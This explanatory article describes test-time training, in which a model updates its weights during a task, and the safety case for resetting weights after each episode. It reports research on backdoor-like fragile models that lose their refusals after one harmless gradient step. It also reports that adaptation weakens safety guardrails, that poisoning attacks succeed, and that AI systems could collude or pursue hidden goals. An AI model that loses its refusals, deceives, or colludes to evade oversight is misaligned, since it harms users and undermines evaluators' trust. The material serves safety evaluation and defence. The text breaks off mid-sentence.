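# Resetting a model's weights after each task to keep the deployed model fixed

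## How a model can change its weights during a task, and what a reset restores

Test-time training (TTT) is a family of machine-learning methods in which a model keeps changing its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while people are using it. The changes are based on data from the current task and are meant to improve the model's performance on it. As a result, the model that answers is not exactly the one its developer tested. One proposal is to discard the changes after each task and restore the tested weights, so that the next task starts from a known point. Supporters believe this would keep safety test results meaningful. Critics reply that the changed model has already finished the task before the reset, and others would rather keep the changes but limit them.

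### Weights, training and release

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for each possible next token. The calculation consists of many layers of multiplication and addition, and the weights are the numbers the network multiplies by. Large models have billions of weights.

A new network's weights are random, and so is its output. Training corrects this by repetition. The training program runs the network on an example and computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gave the right answer a low probability. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. The full list of these effects is the gradient, and the program uses it to shift every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

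θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The optimizer is the part of the program that takes the steps. Inference means using the trained network to make predictions from text, and the weights normally don't change while it runs.

Most developers still train a model, freeze its weights, test it and then release it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the train-then-infer paradigm. The tests support the developer's safety claims, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests. The released model is the base model, and every user gets the same weights, θ0. A frozen model can still adjust to a task in one sense, through in-context learning, where examples in the prompt affect its answers but leave θ0 unchanged.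 Test-time training (TTT) changes the weights themselves during the task.

### One episode, step by step

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, applied TTT to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows between two and seven pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. One puzzle goes like this:

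1. The system starts from θ0, in this case a Llama model that the researchers had already fine-tuned on synthetic puzzles.
2. It builds a temporary training set out of the puzzle itself. It hides the answer to one of the example pairs and treats that pair as a question, with the remaining pairs as demonstrations. Doing this for each pair in turn gives several small puzzles with known answers. Flips, rotations and colour swaps multiply them, up to a limit of 250 examples.
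3. It takes a small number of gradient steps on this set and arrives at new weights θ'.
4. The adapted model, with weights θ', answers the real question. It does so for several rotated and flipped versions of the grid, and a vote among the results picks the two final guesses.
5. The system sets θ' aside, and the next puzzle begins again from θ0.

The model trains only on the examples that any solver would see, never on the true answer to the new grid. An episode is the period between one return to θ0 and the next, and an adapt-then-answer procedure is the fixed routine of starting from θ0, adapting and answering. On one data-centre graphics processor, a hundred puzzles took about twelve hours, or about seven minutes each. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) reports a similar arrangement for ARC, with a fresh start from the base model for every puzzle. It reports training times of 12 or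 51 seconds per puzzle on a single consumer graphics card, depending on the base model.

An episode can be much longer. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) use a whole training run on a single open problem, such as tightening a mathematical bound or writing a faster program for a graphics processor. At each step, the model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, makes 512 attempts, a scoring program grades them, and a gradient update shifts the weights towards the kind of attempt that scored best. After 50 steps, which cost around $500 in total, the procedure returns the best solution it found but not the adapted model, which the researchers regard as only a means to that solution.

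### The choice between discarding and carrying on

The choice between a reset and its alternative goes back to the paper that named test-time training, *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2020). Sun, Wang and colleagues wanted image classifiers to cope with pictures unlike those in their training data, such as blurred or noisy ones. A new picture arrives without a label to train on, so they gave the network a side task. The system rotates the picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicts the angle, which the system already knows. The network's lower layers serve both tasks, and above them one branch predicts the angle while the other names the object. Gradient steps on the rotation task adjust the lower layers, and the object branch then works from the adjusted layers.

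Sun and colleagues defined two versions. The standard version starts every picture from the weights that came out of ordinary training, takes ten gradient steps, makes its prediction and discards the update. The online version starts each picture from the weights that the previous picture left behind, and takes one step. If A stands for the adaptation routine and x_t for the picture that arrives at time t, the two are:

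standard: θ_t = A(θ0, x_t)

online: θ_t = A(θ_{t−1}, x_t)

These formulas differ only in their starting point. Under the standard version, the weights used to label a picture depend on θ0, that picture, and any randomness in the routine. Under the online version, they also depend on every earlier picture and the order in which the pictures came. Reproducing a particular online prediction therefore requires the whole history or a saved copy of the weights at that moment. Sun and colleagues proposed the online version for streams in which the pictures come from the same source or a slowly changing one, where it was often more accurate than the standard version.

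The standard version of test-time training (TTT) resets the weights after each episode. The online version uses persistent adaptation, carrying weight changes over from one episode to the next. Niu and colleagues call these episodic and continual persistence, and add that the distinction is independent of how much data goes into each update. Their example is Tent, a method that adjusts an image classifier batch by batch to make its predictions more confident. The same Tent update can run with or without resets, so the name of a method often doesn't show whether changes persist, and whoever deploys the system decides.

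### What a reset involves

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) give an example in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, under the heading "Episodic Reset Protocol". They study language models that can tell what a character in a story believes but often fail to predict what the character will do next. In their main set-up, an episode has up to four answered questions and one held-out question. The system trains a small set of added weights on the answered questions for three gradient steps. The adapted model then scores the possible answers to the held-out question. Before the next episode, the program returns the added weights to their initial values and clears the optimizer's state. For a model with seven or eight billion weights, an episode takes about 0.4 seconds, including less than 0.05 seconds for the reset.

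The optimizer's state is easy to overlook. Saxena and colleagues use AdamW, a common optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to compute each new step. If a program restored the weights but left those averages in place, the next episode would begin at exactly θ0, but the previous task's gradients would still influence its first step. The resulting θ' would depend partly on someone else's data, and comparing the starting weights with θ0 would not reveal this. Sun and colleagues did not face this problem because they used a plainer optimizer with its momentum, the equivalent memory, set to zero.

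Saxena and colleagues reset the model before each episode. Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?*, reset it after each task. Their program saves a copy of the added weights, updates them for 16 steps on the user's question, generates the answer and then copies the saved values back. Either order gives the next task the same start, as long as the restoring step runs. Resetting beforehand leaves the last adapted model in memory until another task arrives, while resetting afterwards works only if the program reaches its final lines.

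The designer also decides where an episode ends. One of Saxena and colleagues' benchmarks follows a character's changing beliefs through five scenes. For some of their methods on that benchmark, they keep the adaptation through all the questions about one character's story and reset the weights only between stories.

### Adapters, direct edits and fast weights

What a reset has to put back depends on which numbers moved, and systems differ a good deal on this.

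The added weights in the last two examples form an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a program can train, remove or store while the base weights stay untouched. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Where the base model multiplies by a large matrix W0, the adapted model multiplies by

W = W0 + BA

where B and A are two thin matrices and only they change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, W0 holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 (the width of the thin matrices, and the value Saxena and colleagues chose) holds about 66,000. Training begins with the product BA at zero, so at the outset the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model. A reset here consists of dropping the adapter or returning it to its starting values, and θ0 needs no restoring because it never changed. Niu and colleagues note that this separation makes adaptations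 easier to reverse than updates to the full model, and also easier to store. The small file that a system can delete in an instant is just as convenient to keep.

Direct edits change the base weights themselves. *ETT* (Zahirnia, Golpayegani and colleagues, 2025) uses them to let small language models handle documents far longer than the models were built for. The system cuts the document into overlapping pieces of 512 tokens and trains the model on them ten times, so that the weights absorb some of the content. The model then answers a question without the document in its context, and the system resets the parameters to θ0 just before returning the answer. Because direct edits overwrite the original weights, the system needs a clean copy to reload. Reversing the updates would only approximate θ0, since computers round at every step. During training, gradients and optimizer state also add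 about three times the model's size in memory. Zahirnia and colleagues got better scores by training only one layer in each block of the network, about 30 per cent of the weights, than by training everything, and this also leaves fewer weights to reload at a reset.

In other systems, certain layers update as the model reads, with no separate training phase before the answer. Researchers call the changing numbers fast weights. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses one existing matrix in some of the model's layers as fast weights. The model processes the text in chunks, typically of 512 or 1,024 tokens. The system takes one gradient step on each chunk after the model has processed it, so the model processes the fifth chunk with a matrix that the first four have altered. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) does something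 similar in the last quarter of the network's blocks, using a base model trained for such updates. This second method also trains on the text the model writes, once there is enough to fill a batch.

Fast weights form a sequence W0, W1, W2 and so on rather than a single θ', and different parts of one answer can come from different members of the sequence. A reset returns the layers to W0, usually when the document ends. Feng and colleagues reset at document boundaries, and *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) describes the same rule for ordinary open models with no special preparation. The interval can be much shorter. In one experiment in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026), the system discards the update after every chunk the model itself generated, so the model can still read its own text but that text leaves no lasting change in its weights.

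It is not always clear whether fast weights count as model weights in the sense relevant here. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) separates a state that changes with each text from "slow" parameters θ that stay fixed. On that description, the model never changes, and a reset only clears its working memory. Akyürek and colleagues treat such designs as related to their own method but distinct from it. In-place designs, such as that of Feng and colleagues, are harder to classify because their fast weights start out as part of the trained model.

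### Why researchers reset

Most researchers who reset a model's weights do so for accuracy or simplicity. Tandon and colleagues explain that test examples are usually independent, so learning from one doesn't help with the next. Yuan and colleagues reset to stop one example from contaminating another, and Feng and colleagues to keep the content of one document from leaking into the next. Saxena and colleagues reset to measure the effect of each scenario in isolation, but they consider resetting a poor fit for stories in which beliefs develop over time.

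Researchers who study models that adapt over long streams of changing data are mainly concerned with accuracy, which can collapse as errors build up. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) treats resetting as a remedy for this collapse and looks for the right time to do it. Because a full reset would also erase useful learning, the method resets selectively and tries to recover the most important knowledge. This is sensible if the goal is high accuracy, but a selective reset does not return the model to θ0.

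The reset can also support a safety argument, which places stricter requirements on how the reset works. The argument is that the developer's tests apply to the exact weights from which each task begins. This requires the reset to return every changed weight to its tested value and clear the optimizer's stored state, even when keeping some of the learning would have improved the next answer.

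## The case for resetting: every task starts from the tested model

To test a model's safety, a developer might run it on a few thousand prompts, count how often it refuses the harmful ones and publish the rate. Anyone who relies on that rate assumes it will still describe the model six months later, with new users. This is a fair assumption if the model's weights are frozen, but not if it keeps learning from its users. Resetting the weights after each task is meant to make the assumption hold again while still letting the model learn within a task.

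### What tests before release take for granted

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, call the two halves of this assumption temporal invariance and user invariance. A given input should produce the same range of outputs, with the same probabilities, whenever it arrives and whoever sends it. Continual learning, meaning learning that goes on after release, breaks this rule, and they divide it into three levels:

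- **In-context:** the system picks up information during a session and loses it when the session ends.
- **Storage-based:** the system writes to a store outside the model, such as a chatbot's memory feature, and reads from it in later sessions.
- **Parameter-based:** the system's own parameters, such as its weights, change with experience, and the changes persist across sessions.

In-context learning can already make a model less likely to refuse requests as a conversation gets longer, and some attacks exploit this. But a developer can test for the problem before release by holding long conversations with the model, and the findings stay useful because every later conversation starts from the same model that was tested.

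Pacchiardi and colleagues list test-time training as an example of parameter-based learning. A system with resets doesn't quite fit that label, because their definition requires changes that persist. The system learns by changing its weights, but it loses what it learned when the episode ends, as happens with in-context learning. If that loss is what makes in-context learning testable, it should help make learning in weights testable too.

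*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot to show what can happen without resets. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. If its weights stayed frozen, these findings would hold until the next version. Instead, the weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users object to refusals, often with good cause, and CodeBot learns that a user who objects is usually harmless. Over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, although nobody has attacked it.

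Government testing also depends on the deployed model staying fixed. An AI safety institute tests a model M and writes a report, which is useful because the public then gets M. If M learns in use, it becomes M′, then M″, and the report describes a model nobody is using any more.

Testing again after every change would solve this in principle, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible for general-purpose systems that adapt often and separately for each user. Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, makes the same point about cost and adds that developers can't keep repeating the expensive reinforcement learning that shapes a model's behaviour before release. Both Chan and the Oxford essay also note that a model that learns from everything it sees will learn from the tests too, and may get better at passing them without getting safer. With a reset, testers can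 repeat a test as often as they like without making lasting changes to the weights.

### A fixed function of the input

The central argument for the reset is easiest to see as a formula. Let x be everything the system receives during an episode, T the adaptation routine, and f(x; θ) the output that a model with weights θ produces from x. With a reset, the system's output is

F(x) = f(x; T(θ0, x))

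The developer fixed θ0, T and f before release, so only x can vary. The weights change during the episode, but the same x always changes them in the same way. The whole adapt-then-answer procedure is therefore as fixed as a frozen model, and the developer can test it as a single object. If the procedure is random, F(x) is a fixed probability distribution over outputs for each x, as it is for an ordinary language model.

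With persistent adaptation, the output in episode t is

F_t(x_t) = f(x_t; T(θ_{t−1}, x_t))

where θ_{t−1} depends on all the earlier inputs and their order. Two people who type the same question can get different answers because of what a third person typed the week before. A test before release covers F_1, and perhaps a few of the functions that follow it along one particular history.

Pacchiardi and colleagues favour trying to predict how a learning system will develop, but they warn that this may run into the same difficulty as long-range weather forecasting, in which tiny differences in the starting conditions grow until prediction fails. One pair of histories that diverged from nearly identical starts would show that a system has this problem, but testers could not rule it out by observing any number of histories that stayed close together. Resetting limits the period a tester has to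 worry about to one episode, although it doesn't make the learning process any more predictable.

The argument holds only if the developer tests F itself, with adaptation switched on, since even a few updates can change how a model behaves. A refusal rate measured on the frozen base model describes f(x; θ0), which is a different function. The developer also has to keep T unchanged after testing, because a higher learning rate or a few extra gradient steps would create a new F.

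Long episodes weaken the argument. For an agent that works for several days, x includes every file it opens and every web page it loads, and many of these depend on what the agent did earlier. F is still a fixed function, but it has so many possible inputs that tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them. The argument is most convincing for short tasks, such as answering one question about a document.

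### What 3,000 clean tests can support

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 test episodes with adaptation on, resets the model after each one, and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each episode fails with probability p, the chance of n episodes in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a p of roughly 3/n, which is the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval. For 3,000 episodes, that limit is about 0.1 per cent per episode. *Missing data as data* attributes this shortcut, called the rule of three, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for medical trials in which no patient had a particular side effect.

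With resets, this limit applies to every episode after release, provided that users' inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Each episode is then a fresh draw from the same process.

With persistent adaptation, 3,000 clean episodes in a row are much weaker evidence, because they form one history of one changing model. To get the same 0.1 per cent limit for the millionth episode, the developer would need 3,000 separate histories, each a million episodes long, or three billion episodes in total. Even then, the evidence would count only if the simulated users resembled the real ones throughout.

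The limit from 3,000 clean tests, 0.1 per cent, still allows about 1,000 failures in a million episodes. Lowering it to one failure per million would take three million clean tests. That is about 40 years on one processor at the seven minutes per puzzle that Akyürek and colleagues needed, or two weeks at the 0.4 seconds per episode that Saxena and colleagues reported. Whether a developer can get good evidence about F therefore depends a great deal on how long T takes to run.

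Testing can miss rare failures even when a model is frozen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. Failures too rare to appear in testing can therefore appear in use, even when both sets of queries come from the same distribution. To forecast such failures, they estimate the probability, which may be tiny, that the model produces a harmful output for each test query. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

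Jones and colleagues worked with fixed models. Their method should also work for a system that resets, because a tester can run the same query many times from the same starting weights and estimate its failure probability while leaving adaptation on. If updates persisted, that probability could change from one run to the next, and the curve they extrapolate would no longer describe a single model.

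These calculations don't cover a user who is trying to cause harm, because such a user searches for the rare input that works instead of drawing inputs at random from the test distribution. Once they find it, it doesn't matter that the failure affects only one input in ten million. Resetting helps them in one way, since an attack that works on a fixed function will work again tomorrow, but it hinders slower attacks. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe an attacker who sends a series of harmless-looking requests for chemistry tutoring, each moving the model a little closer to answering dangerous questions. If each request is a separate episode, resetting erases the progress each time. The attacker would have to fit the whole series into one episode, where the developer could have tested for it.

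### How far the weights can move

Resetting also limits drift, the growing distance between the model in use and the model that the developer tested. Suppose that each episode moves the weights by a distance δ. With a reset after each episode, the weights are never further than δ from the tested weights, θ0. Without resets, the distance after 10,000 episodes depends on how much the moves point in the same direction.

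If the moves point in unrelated random directions, they are almost at right angles to each other, because the space has billions of dimensions. By Pythagoras's theorem, their squared lengths then add up to about 10,000δ², so the total distance is about 100δ. If the moves all point in the same direction, the total distance is 10,000δ.

Real updates probably fall between these cases. The moves that weaken CodeBot's refusals line up, since each satisfied user pushes the weights in the same direction. An attacker would also try to make the moves line up.

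The size of δ matters too. A few gradient steps on one puzzle might move the weights very little, while the 50-step training run of Yuksekgonul and colleagues could move them much further. Resetting stops drift from accumulating across episodes but doesn't limit how far the weights can move within one.

The distance a model's weights move is also a poor guide to harm. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* compares small models that learned from different kinds of text. A model that learned from its own output moved a relative distance of 0.0086 from its starting weights and became much worse at predicting human writing. Another, which learned from text generated by a frozen copy, moved further, 0.0139, but was damaged far less. A third, which learned from real books, moved furthest, 0.0176, and its predictions improved. The cap on distance is a reason to expect a resetting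 model to stay close to its tested behaviour, but it can't replace a test of that behaviour.

The same experiments provide better evidence that harm can accumulate. The researchers had each model write about 128,000 tokens and compared keeping the updates from that text with discarding them. The results differed little for the first several thousand tokens. By the end, the smallest model's prediction error on human-written text was 3.01 nats higher when it kept the updates. Nats are logarithmic units, and a gap this size means the model typically gave the correct next token about one-twentieth of the probability. Resetting the fast weights after every eight chunks of text reduced the gap to 0.175 nats, a factor of about 1.2, but it also lost more than half of the benefit of learning from real text.

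*What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different kind of system. A world model is a network that predicts the results of possible actions so that a planning program can choose between them. In a setting with more updates per episode, the loss from never resetting grew from 10.7 points in the first stage of the stream to 18.0 in the second and 24.0 in the third.

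Both experiments measured how well a model does its job, not whether it refuses harmful requests. They show that retained updates can do damage that a short test would miss. Expecting the same of safety behaviour is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one, since refusals depend on the same weights as everything else the model does.

### Keeping one user's data away from the next

Lampson (1973) considered a version of this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure the program doesn't leak it. In the simplest leak Lampson lists, the program has memory, so it can collect one caller's data and hand it to a later caller. His first requirement was therefore that a confined program "must be memoryless", keeping nothing from one call to the next.

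A model that keeps its adaptations between tasks breaks this requirement. Private details from one person's documents may end up in the weights and appear in someone else's answer. Harmful material can spread the same way, so that a single malicious user affects everyone who comes afterwards. A reset prevents both kinds of leak through the weights, because the next user gets weights that contain nothing from the last one.

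Giving each user a separate adapter would also keep one user's sessions from affecting another's. It would not protect users from their own earlier sessions, in which a poisoned web page or a single bad interaction might have permanently changed the adapter. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) raises this concern about the stored memory of AI agents. An agent stores a passing mistake and later retrieves it as established knowledge, so a temporary failure becomes lasting. The same could happen with weights, and it would be harder to spot because nobody can read weights as they can read a note.

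Lampson points out that a program can leak information not only through its memory but also through files, messages to other programs, the bill it sends to the customer, and the load it places on the machine. Resetting the weights addresses only the memory inside the model.

### Replaying incidents and undoing changes

To reproduce a failure in a system that resets, an investigator needs a copy of θ0, the adaptation routine, the episode's inputs and the random numbers the system used. A developer can store the first two once and log the other two for each episode. Small differences between processors may prevent an exact match, but the investigator can still run the episode many times and see how often the failure recurs.

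The investigator can also run the same inputs with adaptation switched off. If the base model fails in the same way, the fault was there before release. If it doesn't, the adaptation probably caused the failure. According to the Oxford essay, finding the cause becomes harder once models learn in use, because the harm could come from the original training, later learning or both. With persistent adaptation, the later learning may include contributions from millions of people.

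Removing what a model has learned is even harder. If a system retrieves a harmful document from a store, someone can delete the document. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay compares removing a harmful pattern from the weights to brain surgery, and says nobody knows how to do it reliably. A developer who keeps old copies of the weights can restore one, but first has to notice the problem and work out when it began. In the CodeBot example, refusals weaken so gradually that there may be no obvious point to go back to.

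A reset undoes every change made to the weights during a task, including changes nobody noticed. This may be its most practical advantage, because resetting works without a monitoring system that can recognise a bad update.

### Who argues for this

Few researchers have argued on safety grounds for resetting test-time updates. The Oxford essay suggests limiting drift and monitoring more closely, but not resetting. Pacchiardi and colleagues come closer by suggesting stopping a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where its behaviour is predictable. Resetting after every episode would be a strict way to do that.

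*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) predates most work on test-time training but comes closest to a general defence of resetting. It proposed Comprehensive AI Services, in which many systems carry out limited tasks and no single agent does everything. Drexler thought that an intelligent system need not learn as it works, and that people expect it to only because humans do. An expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems, and software developers routinely separate learning from performance. Each released version of an AI system, he wrote, can be "a fixed, stable software object". A system that learns as it works changes and may become unstable, which makes it harder to control.

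Drexler also thought forgetting was useful when several AI systems check each other's work. Systems that interact repeatedly and remember what happened have more opportunity to cooperate in deceiving their users. He suggested using fixed copies with no memory, so that they make each decision without information about earlier ones.

Test-time training only partly fits this scheme. Drexler wanted to keep learning and performance separate, but test-time training combines them within each episode. A reset restores the separation only between episodes.

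*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar case for a proposed system called Scientist AI, which would answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Every query would go to a fresh instance with no memory of earlier queries, and identical queries would get identical results. The paper warns that an AI with a lasting internal state could build up a picture of its own situation and use it to pursue hidden goals. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* raises the related concern that a language model with lasting memory will gather new beliefs and may come to act on different values.

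An earlier paper on question-answering systems, *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), applies the idea of separate episodes to rewards. If a system cares about its reward over many questions, it might give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. The paper proposes a reward that depends only on the next answer. Resetting the weights would not limit the system's aims in this way, because a base model with long-term aims would start every episode with them.

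Drexler's proposal also addresses the most obvious objection to resets, that they discard useful learning. He expected developers to collect data from many copies of a system, use it to train an improved version centrally, and test that version before releasing it. A company that resets its model could do the same with records of past tasks, if its users agreed. Each reset would still erase what the model had learned during the task, but that learning could return in the next tested release.

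## The case that the adapted model must itself be tested

A reset happens after the model has finished its work. Suppose a coding agent adapts to a company's software for an hour and then deletes a customer database. Restoring the weights gives the next customer the original model, but it doesn't recover the database. The agent deleted it while running on the adapted weights θ', which existed only during that episode and which nobody had tested.

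The main objection to relying on resets for safety is that the adapted model must itself be tested. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper about updating models after release, points out that benchmark reports, red-team reviews (in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour) and outside approvals all apply to one specific set of weights, so changing the weights means "loss of certification". By this strict standard, a system with resets loses its certification early in every task and regains it only when the work is done.

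How much this matters depends on whether θ' behaves like θ0. A recent theorem shows that testers can't assume the model's refusals will survive a few gradient steps, even though those steps change most weights very little. Experiments on ordinary models suggest that refusals sometimes weaken.

### Identical answers, different reactions to training

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, start by defining good behaviour before and after an update. Let O be a set of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a question and an answer that the model must not give to it. A model is aligned in the static sense if it gives none of these answers. Now take a set of training examples V and update the model once:

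θ⁺ = θ − α ∇L(θ; V)

The model is robust to V if it still gives none of the forbidden answers after this step, whatever the step size α. This is a weak requirement, since most test-time training takes several steps.

According to the theorem, static alignment does not imply robustness. This holds for any choice of O and V, even if V is harmless and unrelated to the forbidden questions. A black-box test, which looks only at a model's answers, cannot establish before the update that the model is robust, even with unlimited questions.

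The reason is that two networks can give identical answers and still react differently to training. The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, f(x) = w2·w1·x. In one version both weights are 1. In another, w1 is 10 and w2 is 0.1. Both networks return their input unchanged, so no question can tell them apart. In training, however, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. For a training example with x = 1, and with the learning rate times the error equal to 0.01, one step gives

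w1 ← w1 − 0.01·w2

w2 ← w2 − 0.01·w1

The balanced network ends up with two weights of 0.99 and multiplies its input by about 0.98. The lopsided network ends up with weights of 9.999 and 0, so it returns zero for every input.

The proof applies this idea to larger networks by writing the final layer as a product of two matrices, W2W1, and replacing them with W2A and A⁻¹W1. The matrix A cancels out, so every answer stays the same, but the gradients change. Bakman and colleagues show that a suitable A makes the network give a chosen forbidden answer after one step on V. The number of these hidden answers can grow in proportion to the network's width.

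The proof needs several assumptions:

- An aligned and robust network exists to begin with, and a simpler network can approximate it closely.
- The loss is the squared error, although Bakman and colleagues say the argument extends to many other losses.
- The update changes only the last two layers, and the layer between them has at least two units.
- The network makes some error on V, because otherwise the gradient would be zero and nothing would change.
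- Certain coincidences don't occur, such as the update data being exactly at right angles to the forbidden question in the network's internal representation.

None of these restrictions is very demanding. A more important one is that the tester only questions the model before the update. The theorem doesn't apply to a tester who updates the model before questioning it, or to one who examines the weights. In the small example, anyone who looked at the weights would notice the 10 and the 0.1, but nobody can read a large network so easily.

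### Language models built to fail

Bakman and colleagues then deliberately built language models with this weakness. They trained Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B to behave well before any further update but badly after a single gradient step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers.

Before the update, the fragile Llama responded safely to 95.4 per cent of the requests in AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions. After one harmless step, this fell to 8.5 per cent. In other tests, the same treatment made the model give false answers to trivia questions, which cut its accuracy from 55 to 6 per cent. It also brought back all the private information the model was supposed to have forgotten.

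Bakman and colleagues describe the unmodified models as stable under the same updates. That is fair for Llama, whose AdvBench score stayed at 97 per cent or higher, but Mistral's score fell from 85.2 to 78.6 per cent after one step on maths problems, which is about 33 more unsafe answers in 500.

The fragile models reacted differently to different kinds of harmless data. New examples from Alpaca reduced the fragile Llama's score to 9.4 per cent, and examples from Dolly, another instruction collection, reduced it to 22.3 per cent. After a step on maths problems the score was still 92.3 per cent, so a tester who had tried only maths would have passed this model.

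The size of the step also mattered. Bakman and colleagues built another fragile Llama for steps ten times as large as in the main experiment, and updating it on maths problems was enough to make it harmful. Its average score on AdvBench, on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful), rose from 1.03 to 4.85. With steps ten times smaller than in the main experiment, they could not produce a model that passed the tests before the update and failed them afterwards.

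These experiments show that such models can exist, but not that they are common. Bakman and colleagues say they don't know whether ordinary training ever produces one, although they think it might produce milder versions that fail only after many harmless updates. They acknowledge that their fragile models, unlike the networks in the proof, don't give exactly the same answers as the originals, so a broad enough test might expose them. They reply that whoever builds the model can include the test questions in its training.

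For a company that trains its own models, the result mostly shows how little its tests can prove. A company that adapts someone else's model is more directly at risk. Resets would help hide the problem, because a fragile model would pass every inspection between tasks but fail during the tasks.

### Ordinary models adapting to a single request

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that a model that keeps learning could accidentally unlearn its safety training. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, found that this can begin within a single request. They reset the weights after every answer, so changes could not build up across requests.

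In Antonelli and colleagues' mildest experiment, the system took one to ten gradient steps on the user's request, learning only to predict the request's words, and then answered it. The training used no other data, so it included no examples of harmful answers. The researchers generated ten responses to each of 50 harmful requests and counted the requests that the model answered harmfully at least once. The table gives these counts as percentages for seven open models with adapters.

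| Model | No adaptation | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 26 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 38 | 16 | 4 | 14 |
| Gemma 7B | 10 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama3 8B | 2 | 0 | 22 | 22 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama3 70B | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Average | 4 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 6 |

Antonelli and colleagues report that adaptation raised the average from 4 to 17 per cent. The 17 per cent figure measures each model at the number of steps where it did worst. A company would more likely choose one setting and keep it, and at any fixed number of steps the average is between 6 and 13 per cent, still above the 4 per cent for models that didn't adapt.

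Each of the 50 requests counts for two percentage points, so the small changes in Qwen3 32B and Llama3 70B amount to one or two requests and could easily be chance. The change in Llama3 8B is much too large to be chance. When the researchers trained all of its weights instead of an adapter, the number of requests it answered went from one (2 per cent) to none after one step and twelve (24 per cent) after two.

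The effect was similar on a second set of 100 harmful requests, so it is not specific to the first 50. The average rose from about 5 to 23 per cent, again using each model's worst result. This measure counts a request if any of ten responses is harmful, which suits a user who keeps trying. The harmful share of all responses to the first set rose from about 1 to 8 per cent.

Antonelli and colleagues found that adaptation, in which a model learns to predict the words of a request, made models more compliant in general. Llama3 8B, for example, refused 30 per cent of a set of harmless requests before adaptation and 10 per cent after two steps with an adapter. Many users would welcome that change, but the model had not become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

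Training for more steps often did less damage than training for one or two. This may be because repeated training on a single sentence garbles the output, and the researchers counted garbled responses as safe.

The two largest models in the table held up well, but their size may not be the reason. Antonelli and colleagues reused settings from smaller models and think better-tuned settings might have a stronger effect. They also adapted Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 120B through Tinker, a commercial service for training models, and neither answered any of the 50 requests after five or ten steps. This is weak evidence that the service itself provides protection, because Qwen3 8B answered only one request at those settings on the researchers' own machines. All these models are also much less capable than the best of 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to newer systems.

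### Hostile users and a check before the answer

The results are much worse when a hostile user can influence what the model trains on. In that setting, Antonelli and colleagues obtained harmful answers to more than nine in ten requests on average, despite resetting the weights every time. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied systems that keep their updates until a conversation ends. They found that hostile users succeeded more often with updates enabled than disabled, while updates on harmless text made little difference. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of training tends to strengthen whichever behaviour already dominates, safe or harmful.

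A company can examine θ' before letting it answer. Antonelli and colleagues propose a detector that compares the model before and after adaptation, using a private list of 100 harmful requests, each with the opening words of a compliant answer. For request q_i and opening t_i, it calculates

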